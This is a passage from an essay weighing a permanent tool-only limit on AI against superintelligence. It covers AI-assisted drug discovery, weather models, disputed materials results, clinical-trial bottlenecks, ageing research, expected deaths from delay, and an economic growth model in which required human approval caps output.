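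In September 2026, China conditionally approved Mprosevir, a drug for mild to moderate COVID-19 that AI helped to find, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. A chemical screening method did most of the narrowing, reducing a library of 49 billion compounds to just over 100. An AI model then cut the list to nine in a few days, which saved some laborious testing, and six of the nine proved highly active in tests. The developers took three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing the trials.

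Singh describes another tool that has reached practice, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. In December 2025 it became the first AI tool the FDA qualified for use in drug trials. It doesn't make discoveries itself, but more consistent scoring could make trials more reliable.

### Weather and materials

AI has moved from research to daily use faster in weather forecasting than in medicine. DeepMind's GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, and repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared GraphCast with the leading conventional system, which solves the equations of physics on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures and produced a forecast in less than a minute on one specialised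 chip.

In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, put its own AI model into operation alongside it. Forecasters can check a prediction against the real weather within days, so they learned quickly whether to trust the new models. The AI still depends on the older science, because it learned from decades of weather records that physical models helped reconstruct.

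Materials science shows how a large number of predictions can mislead. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind introduced GNoME, a system that proposes crystal structures and estimates whether they would be stable. They reported 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the sampled compounds were small variations on known materials.

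A robotic laboratory at Berkeley called A-Lab met a similar objection. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new ones. The robots had worked, but nobody had checked the software's results carefully enough. Leeman's team thought the software had often misread X-ray measurements and mistaken known compounds for new ones.

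### What general models have added

General models have begun to produce research of their own. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, though a person must still confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Until other mathematicians have examined the manuscripts, their number is weak evidence of how much they add to mathematics.

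It can also be hard to tell how much a model did alone. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If that account is right, the discovery is weaker evidence of what AI can do on its own, though it may be a good example of a general model helping specialists.

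With Google's AI co-scientist, a scientist states a goal, and several agents based on Google's general model Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank the best. In one test in 2025, the system took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. *New Scientist* later pointed out that an earlier paper by the team contained an important part of the answer. The system may have combined published clues well, which is useful, but the test does not show that it could have found the answer without them.

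### Effects on science as a whole

A successful tool can still be bad for science if it draws everyone to the same problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

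To measure the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less of this space than other papers did. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22 percent less around AI research. The range most likely narrowed because AI methods work best where plenty of data already exists.

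AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so their narrower range does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. The threefold difference in output partly reflects who chooses to use AI, although it persisted when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers. The 2.5 percent rise among AlphaFold users is much smaller, but it concerns only one tool. Most of the papers predate large language models, and the evidence on those models is still preliminary.

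AlphaFold, by contrast, widened the range of topics researchers studied. It supplied structures for neglected proteins as well as famous ones, and researchers then spent more time on the neglected ones. A tool that fills in unknowns across a whole field can spread research out, whereas a method that works only on large existing datasets may concentrate it. People who wanted to rely on tools permanently could therefore reduce the narrowing by paying for data in neglected fields.

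Faster research may also have little effect if the delay is elsewhere. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, cites an analysis that compares using AI in science to widening a road when the queue is at a tollbooth. In medicine, clinical trials are an obvious source of delay. A widely reported 2024 preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed that an AI tool had raised the number of new materials found at a large company by 44 percent. In May 2025 MIT, where its author had been a student, said that it had no confidence in the data.

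### What a tool-only rule would allow

Aguirre's rule would permit almost all the specialised systems described here, because none combines broad skill with autonomy. A-Lab is highly autonomous, but it only makes and tests materials. The rule would also permit a general model that answers scientists' questions while they choose the problem and check the result. AI co-scientist is harder to classify, because its agents work together for days after a scientist sets the goal. OpenAI's mathematics model might qualify as a tool if people directed it closely, but not if it chose problems and pursued them unsupervised.

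A limit on computing power would divide the systems differently. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which implies a total of 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about twice the maximum in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Evo 2 has no autonomy and works only with DNA, yet nobody could train a successor of the same size unless the treaty's administrators made an exception. Science would lose less under a tool-only settlement that restricted autonomy than under one that restricted computation alone.

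### How much progress needs an autonomous general agent?

Everything in this record that has reached patients or daily practice, including the weather models, the biopsy program and Mprosevir, came from specialised systems under human direction. So far, almost none of the applied progress has needed an autonomous general agent.

This record is weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Capable general agents are recent and a drug takes years to reach patients, so agents could hardly have contributed to anything approved by 2026. The record also consists of problems that suited narrow tools. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when the bottleneck is clearly defined and there is existing data to learn from. Predicting a protein's shape met both conditions, but working out why a disease begins often meets neither, because researchers may not know what to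 measure.

People still do most of that less tidy work. A general agent might eventually do it faster, but work that is slow for human scientists isn't necessarily beyond them. After AlphaFold supplied the missing structures, biologists began studying what those proteins do and how they relate to disease, and the number of papers was still rising in 2024.

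## Curing ageing and disease without superintelligence

A superintelligence might find cures that human scientists with tools never could, or it might only find the same cures sooner. Most of the debate about AI and medicine is about speed. The best-known estimate of how much time advanced AI could save comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who previously worked in biology and neuroscience.

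### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it to do nearly everything biologists do, from inventing instruments to directing experiments, and stresses that he does not mean a tool for analysing data. A tool-only settlement would therefore forbid it.

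Amodei does not think that intelligence alone can cure diseases quickly. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Biologists seldom have data that separate one effect from thousands of others. Living bodies are hard to predict, and laws and ethics limit what researchers may do to people. When one of these factors holds up the work, extra intelligence helps little. But he expects AI to find ways around some of them over time, such as laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

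He bases his case for speed on the history of biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a method of editing genes. Because many discoveries do not depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue them at once.

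Amodei concludes that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. He expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness within those 5 to 10 years. Cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95 percent or more, and the human lifespan might double to 150 years.

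The history is suggestive, but successful ideas look easier to find in hindsight than they were, and nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that failed. Amodei, whose company sells AI, calls his figures guesses.

He estimates how much powerful AI would speed up progress that human biologists would have made anyway, so by his account humans could find most of these cures without it, though some people would wait a century for them. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 78 percent in 75 years and by 95 percent in almost 150.

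Better tools would shorten the wait. If, for illustration, they doubled the pace of human research, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 25 to 50 years. The last of the cures would then arrive 20 to 40 years later than with powerful AI, compared with 45 to 90 years later if the tools made no difference.

Several commenters under Amodei's essay thought he had underestimated AI because he considers systems only a little cleverer than the best humans and has no argument that progress would stop there. One suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Another doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck was unavoidable when AI could give it far more thought than civilisation has yet given any subject. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself but thinks other limits would increasingly reduce the effect. The commenters are right that nobody can rule out such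 shortcuts, but they did not describe a way to learn a drug's ten-year effects in less than ten years.

### From an idea to a treatment

A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it and test the best candidates in animals. Human trials follow in three phases, and then regulators decide whether doctors may prescribe the drug. The table sets out each step. The times for the trial phases come from the FDA's general guide, and the last three columns are judgements about what each kind of AI could do.

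| Step | Usual time | What tool AI can shorten | What superintelligence might shorten further | What neither can skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Varies; sometimes decades | Predicting structures, finding suspect genes | Working out the causes of poorly understood diseases | Experiments on living cells and animals |
| Designing a molecule | 3 to 4 years | Much of the search | Reaching a good design with fewer attempts | Making and testing the molecule |
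| Animal tests | A year or more | Predicting some toxic effects | Replacing most animals with simulations | Checking the simulations against real bodies |
| Phase 1 | Several months | Choosing doses | Predicting more side effects | Giving the drug to people |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | Choosing suitable patients | Finding drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials | Waiting for the disease to respond |
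| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | Recruitment and paperwork | Finding earlier signs of benefit | Watching for slow or rare effects |
| Approval | 6 to 10 months or more | Preparing and checking documents | Answering regulators' questions faster | A decision about acceptable risk |
| Worldwide supply | Years to decades | Planning production and delivery | Designing cheaper factories and drugs | Building, paying and persuading |

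Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that getting through the American or European regulatory system typically takes seven to eight years. OpenAI says clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average. Part of that time passes between phases, while developers analyse results, raise money and recruit the next group of patients.

Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. *Sources & Evidence*, a set of notes by Deep Phenotype, cites an analysis of more than 21,000 compounds in which 13.8 percent of those entering phase 1 won approval. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to speed up clinical trials, uses a round figure of 10 percent. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she also gives an average phase 3 success rate of 57.8 percent, about twice the FDA's figure. Multiplying that rate by the FDA's rates for the first two phases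 gives 13 percent of drugs passing all three. The 6 percent calculated earlier from the FDA's rates alone is therefore probably too low.

Raising the success rate would yield more treatments even if trials took just as long. Deep Phenotype cites a catalogue of 17,080 diseases, 92 percent of which have no approved drug. But many of these diseases are rare, and companies neglect rare diseases partly because sales of a cure would not cover the cost of its trials. Greater intelligence would solve that problem only by making development much cheaper.

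Supplying a drug to everyone who needs it can take longer than testing it. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them went without for another decade. Amodei says that successful medicines, unlike some other inventions, generally get used, but that whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere will depend on poverty. A superintelligence could make drugs cheaper, but governments could also do so by paying for them.

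### Would better drugs speed up their own trials?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it does more good than harm. When a treatment works very well, regulators can act quickly, as they did with the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months. He thinks AI-designed drugs could get through the whole process in about a year.

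Teslo replies that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal model, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development. To prove that a drug prevents fractures, researchers have to wait for enough fractures to happen, so they typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

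Her example shows that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial, but Amodei's argument is about how large the benefit is. A much better drug could have a much smaller trial. By the standard formula for such trials, researchers testing a drug that prevents 90 percent of fractures need to see only about a fortieth as many fractures as they would for one that prevents 30 percent.

Safety sets a different limit. However well a drug works, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they must also wait five years. Regulators can approve the drug sooner and keep monitoring it, as they do for urgent treatments, but patients carry more of the risk.

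Researchers can save time by measuring a surrogate endpoint, an early sign of benefit, instead of the benefit itself. Bone density can stand in for fractures, for instance, but getting it accepted took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process more than any lack of scientific skill. She cites research finding that about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers rest on surrogate endpoints, compared with only about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment.

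Much of this improvement is possible without superintelligence. Governments could make companies share trial data or copy Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that patients there get their first dose about twice as quickly as in the United States. Amodei's own proposals for 2026 include using AI to predict toxicity, choose doses and replace some control patients with simulated ones. Narrow tools could do many of these jobs. Delaney, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes an FDA proposal to test AI tools in early-phase trials.

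Simulations still need validation. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends testing the models that support approval against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models. This takes as long as the outcomes take to appear, at least until a model is trusted enough to be used without such testing.

### What human scientists with tools could reach

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, gives a more detailed medical version of Aguirre's argument in *Keep The Future Human* that existing researchers mainly need better tools. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. In AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she proposes expanding the AI tools already helping cancer researchers,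 spending more on promising biology and removing institutional obstacles. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so she too has a stake in the answer.

There is a strong case that AI lacks the data it needs to cure cancer soon. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had spent decades filling a public archive with standardised protein structures. No such archive exists for cancer, which is a group of more than 200 diseases. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same tumour cells evolve in full detail. Old laboratory records are often incomplete, and important measurements may never have been recorded.

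A superintelligence would face these obstacles too. If it has to wait for the same ten-year experiment as human researchers, its lead over them in finding cures is smaller than its lead in ability. But it might choose a better experiment, learn more from the results or invent an instrument that measures living cells without killing them. It might also run far more experiments at once, although Jacob Kimmel, co-founder of the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with delicate laboratory work. His doubts about robots cover the coming years or decades, but a permanent ban would last longer.

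Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, largely agrees with Javorsky but says in *F cancer* that she underrates the need for better algorithms. If he is right, tools need more improvement than she suggests, though better algorithms don't have to be part of autonomous agents.

Without superintelligence, a cure for any particular disease is more likely to be long delayed than lost forever. Some diseases may involve so many interacting causes that no person can understand them. But people can use a pattern without fully understanding it, as they do with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that no scientist could work out by thought alone. Given enough time, people can also collect the data such tools need, and no known disease is provably beyond this method.

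Research without superintelligence also has to remain affordable. OpenAI notes that the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years. At that rate, the cost would rise about a thousandfold over 90 years, and research could stall long before then even if scientists still knew how to continue it. Amodei's assumption that unaided biologists would make a century of progress in a century depends on this trend ending.

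### Research on ageing in 2025 and 2026

Curing individual diseases would lengthen most lives by less than people might expect. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy in the United States, because many of the people saved are old and would soon die of something else. To make lives much longer, doctors would have to slow or reverse ageing.

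Interest in curing ageing and disease without superintelligence has grown faster than the evidence for it. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that the number of longevity clinics rose from fewer than 100 in 2013 to more than 3,000 a decade later. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has set up a prize for a treatment that restores lost muscle, brain and immune function in older people by 2030.

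Human trials so far have been modest. In a trial published in 2025, researchers gave 114 older adults either a placebo or low doses of rapamycin, a drug that lengthens the lives of mice, for 48 weeks. The drug did not significantly reduce deep abdominal fat, the trial's main outcome, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. Another group has proposed giving metformin, a diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and following them for about six years to see whether it delays several age-related diseases. The organisers have spent years seeking money, partly because metformin is a cheap generic that would earn no company much profit.

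Partial reprogramming is more ambitious. In 2006 Japanese researchers found four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Biologists now try to switch on some of these genes briefly, so that a cell recovers youthful features while remaining the same kind of cell. If the process goes too far, cells can lose their function or form tumours. In 2020 a team at Harvard used three of the genes to restore some sight in mice with damaged optic nerves. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences said that the FDA had cleared it to begin the first human trial, in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. Because this early trial involves only one part of the eye, it can test whether the method is safe there but not whether it would make a whole person younger.

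Amodei defends a lifespan of 150 partly by pointing out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. This is the weakest part of his medical case. Much of the earlier rise came from saving children, who gained sixty or seventy years each, and that gain cannot be repeated. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues reported in 2024 that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen more slowly since 1990. They thought it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men would reach 100 this century unless medicine slowed ageing, but Amodei predicts that it will. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, which is better evidence than the trend, though many results in rodents do not carry over to people.

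Estimates of how much life medicine could add vary widely. In a podcast interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, the cardiologist Eric Topol discussed changes that might add several healthy years, perhaps a decade. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 percent a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). No experiment has stopped ageing in any mammal. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, in case the underlying processes resist treatment.

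Testing any of these claims takes time. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers of image and language models could see at once whether a change had helped, whereas the long-term effects of a treatment appear slowly in people. Kimmel has the same difficulty even with monkeys, because no one can measure the lifespans of large numbers of them. Amodei accepts that doctors might double the human lifespan within a decade without knowing it. He thinks the most useful advance would be a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let researchers compare treatments without waiting for people to die.

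Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies ageing, is more hopeful. He argues in FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* that AI could speed up research and testing over the next 10 to 15 years by helping scientists interpret data and choose the most informative experiments. A scientist could get much of that help from a model that only answers questions, so his argument supports tool AI as well as superintelligence.

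### Deaths for each year of delay

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. That is the most that one year's delay could cost in lives, and it includes murders, road accidents and deaths that no medicine would prevent. A better estimate multiplies it by the share of deaths that the new cures would prevent and by the chance that superintelligence would deliver them:

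deaths from delay = 62 million × years of delay × share prevented × chance of delivery

Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, according to Transformer, or about 16 percent of all deaths. OpenAI attributes 74 percent of deaths to noncommunicable diseases, which include cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes. The table gives the expected number of deaths from one year of delay. The 5 percent row and the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

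| Deaths prevented | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (a few diseases) | 0.3 million | 1.6 million | 2.8 million |
| 16 percent (all cancer) | 1 million | 5 million | 9 million |
| 74 percent (all noncommunicable diseases) | 4.6 million | 23 million | 41 million |

The largest figure is more than a hundred times the smallest, although every calculation starts from the same 62 million. The expected toll of a 20-year delay could be about 20 million deaths, assuming a 10 percent chance of curing all cancer, or about 460 million, assuming a 50 percent chance of curing all noncommunicable disease.

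The chance of delivery is easy to overestimate because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that superintelligence is aligned, a 70 percent chance that it then finds the cure, and a 70 percent chance that the cure then reaches patients. The chance of all three is 34 percent. The formula also leaves out any deaths a failed superintelligence would cause, which should be included in the net loss.

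The share prevented should include only deaths that tools would not prevent in the meantime. If doctors using tools had already halved deaths from noncommunicable diseases, the remaining share would be 37 percent of the original total. With an even chance of delivery, each year of delay would then lead to about 11 million deaths instead of 23 million.

Preventing a death postpones it, sometimes briefly and sometimes for decades. A cancer patient saved at 85 may die of heart failure at 87, while someone saved at 30 may live another half-century. If a treatment stopped ageing, each death would take away far more years of life.

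Not everyone at risk of disease wants the fastest possible cure. Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" so that society can approach advanced AI more carefully. But she was accepting a short delay for herself, and under a permanent ban the cure might never arrive. If superintelligence had an even chance of curing all noncommunicable disease, the expected toll of a ban would be 23 million deaths a year, which would pass two billion within a century if other tools made no progress against these diseases.

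## How fast an economy can grow when humans make every decision

Critics of a permanent ban also expect it to leave people much poorer than they could have been. Tool AI could do much of the world's work, but under a tool-only settlement people would still make the important decisions, and a person can make only so many in a day. If machines could fill a thousand times as many orders but a manager still had to approve each one, the time managers needed to review orders would limit the company's growth.

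### Weak links

Economists call a task like the manager's a weak link. Production cannot do without it, so its slowness limits total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of economic growth on this idea. People or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Every task is essential, just as a farm that can plough without limit still grows nothing if nobody plants the seed.

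How tightly a weak link limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When s is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When s is between zero and one, total output is finite if even one task's output is finite. When s is one or more, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

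Jones and Tonetti set s at 0.3. They cite three studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, with estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of automating new tasks. Spending on computers also suggests a low value. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown.

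### The ceiling

Suppose that machines make every task free except those that only people may do, and that the human-only tasks account for a share h of all spending today. When s is 0.5, the model takes a simple form. With present output set to 1,

1/Y = h/H + (1 − h)/M

Here Y is total output, H is the output of the human tasks and M is the output of the machine tasks, and both H and M also start at 1. If the machines' output becomes unlimited, the last term shrinks to zero. People produce no more than before, so H is still 1 and Y rises to 1/h. The same steps for any s below one give

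ceiling = (1/h)^(s/(1 − s))

When s is 0.5, output can rise fivefold if h is 20 percent and twentyfold if h is 5 percent. The table shows how much the result depends on s.

| Human-only share of spending (h) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 percent | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| 20 percent | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 5 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
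| 1 percent | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

The top row describes a world where people keep every task they do now, since workers received about 58 percent of US business income in 2023. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all mental work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they estimate is a third of the economy. With s at 0.3, making that work free and unlimited would raise output by less than 20 percent, because the other two-thirds of the economy would limit the gain.

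These figures assume that the number of people doing the human-only tasks stays the same. In practice, workers who lost their jobs to machines could move into those tasks. Once the human tasks are the only limit on output, doubling the number of equally able workers doing them doubles the ceiling. In the extreme case, people do all the work at first and then everyone moves into the remaining 20 percent of tasks. Five times as many people now do those tasks, so the ceiling rises from five times to 25. With only 5 percent of tasks left, it rises from 20 times to 400. Not all workers could retrain as surgeons or safety inspectors, so the true ceiling would lie between the lower and higher figures.

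A law requiring human approval creates a task that machines are not allowed to take over, however good at it they become. In the model, such a task counts the same as one that machines are unable to do, so lawmakers would have some choice over h. Aguirre, for instance, wants people to keep the key decisions, which would leave a much smaller share of human-only work than a rule covering every decision.

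A ceiling on output also matters little while the economy is far below it. At 2 percent growth a year, output takes about 80 years to rise fivefold and 150 years to rise twentyfold.

### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to estimate how much past growth depended on giving machines new tasks. They suppose that US businesses automated no new tasks after 1950, but that the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate. Total factor productivity growth, the part of growth that extra machines and workers cannot explain, actually averaged 1.2 percent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. Without the new automation, 87 percent of that productivity growth would have been lost.

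In the model, a firm automates a task when machines and workers cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later, as the machines improve faster than the workers would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, machines would have kept getting better at the same third of the work, while people improved slowly at the other two-thirds.

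Nobody keeps official records of which tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports, list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. By this measure, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined the estimates with government data on output, capital and labour.

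The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if s is 0.1. If firms automated tasks at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the measured advantage of machines over people almost disappears, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the measurements to find the margin of error. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, credits automation with "around half" of past growth. With automation stopped in 1987, the loss in individual industries ranges from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

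Even the lower figures suggest that growth depends on machines taking over new tasks as well as improving at old ones. A tool-only settlement would be much milder than the 1950 freeze because it would let machines take over most of the tasks people still do.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

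In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of US business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result means that nothing in the model still limits growth. The slides for a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), raise the 2040 figure to 13 percent.

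Jones and Tonetti also run both simulations with 3 percent of tasks permanently closed to machines, the nearest equivalent to requiring human approval. At the historical pace of automation, this restriction makes no visible difference for about 75 years. Growth then falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their own tasks, whereas under full automation it explodes. At the computer industry's pace, the restriction matters before 2060. The growth lost this century by keeping people in charge therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines would otherwise have replaced them.

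### Research that depends on people

Full automation makes growth explosive because machines do every step that leads to better machines. More output means more machines, which do more research, which improves the next machines. If one essential step in research still needs a person, that person's time limits how fast research can produce new ideas.

Jones and Tonetti assume that research needs the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both together. But a law could let AI do all the research while still requiring people to approve what factories and hospitals did with it. Ideas could then multiply while output stayed under the ceiling, growing only as fast as the new ideas helped people do their own tasks better. A tool-only settlement would be stricter, because it would also keep people in research.

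An economy that needs human researchers also needs enough people. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. In their main version of the historical simulation, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and in the very long run

growth in income per person = 19 × population growth

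If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. If the population stops growing, long-run growth falls to zero.

If a shrinking population reduces the number of researchers by 1 percent a year, all future research will add up to only 100 years of work at today's rate (1 ÷ 0.01). Knowledge then approaches a limit, and income per person levels off. Jones and Tonetti do not simulate this case.

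Better tools could offset a decline in the number of researchers. If tools made each researcher 2 percent more productive every year, total research would still grow while the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year. But tools cannot keep up that pace forever if some steps in research always take a fixed amount of human time. Governments could move more people into research, but only until they ran out of suitable candidates. Nobody knows whether birth rates will stay low for centuries. If they do, the loss from a permanent ban on superintelligence would grow with each generation, because a superintelligence could continue research however few people there were.

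A smaller population is less of a problem for approving decisions. Half as many people means half as many approvers but also half as many customers to serve, so the ceiling on income per person stays the same.

### The case for much faster growth

Some critics think Jones and Tonetti greatly underestimate AI. The blogger who writes Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because of robots. He thinks robots will match a typical worker at general labour around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. The blogger predicts that AI will surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Shortages of energy and other inputs would then still slow growth, but the need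 for human labour mostly would not.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds little in the model that is specific to AI. A single pool of new ideas improves all tasks in the model, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. AI in the model cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies paid for them. Coey wrote about an earlier version of the paper, but the March version has the same structure. He admits that it is "vastly easier" to suggest such additions than to build a model that includes them.

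Jones replies to some of this in the talk. Engineers are still working on self-driving cars more than twenty years after a famous robot race in 2005. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, stresses that average US income kept growing at about 2 percent a year while electricity, engines and computers transformed work.

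The historical record is good evidence that an ordinary invention won't cause a sudden jump in growth. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do every task, because no earlier invention could. Jones accepts this, and in the abstract of his essay he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects most of the gain to come only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. He and the blogger disagree largely about when that will happen.

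If the critics are right, a tool-only settlement would give up more growth than the slow simulation implies. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent because he thinks human labour will stop limiting the economy, but the settlement would keep that labour necessary by law. Companies could still recover some of the lost growth by focusing research on the slowest human tasks and giving people better tools for them.

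### Reviewers in software companies

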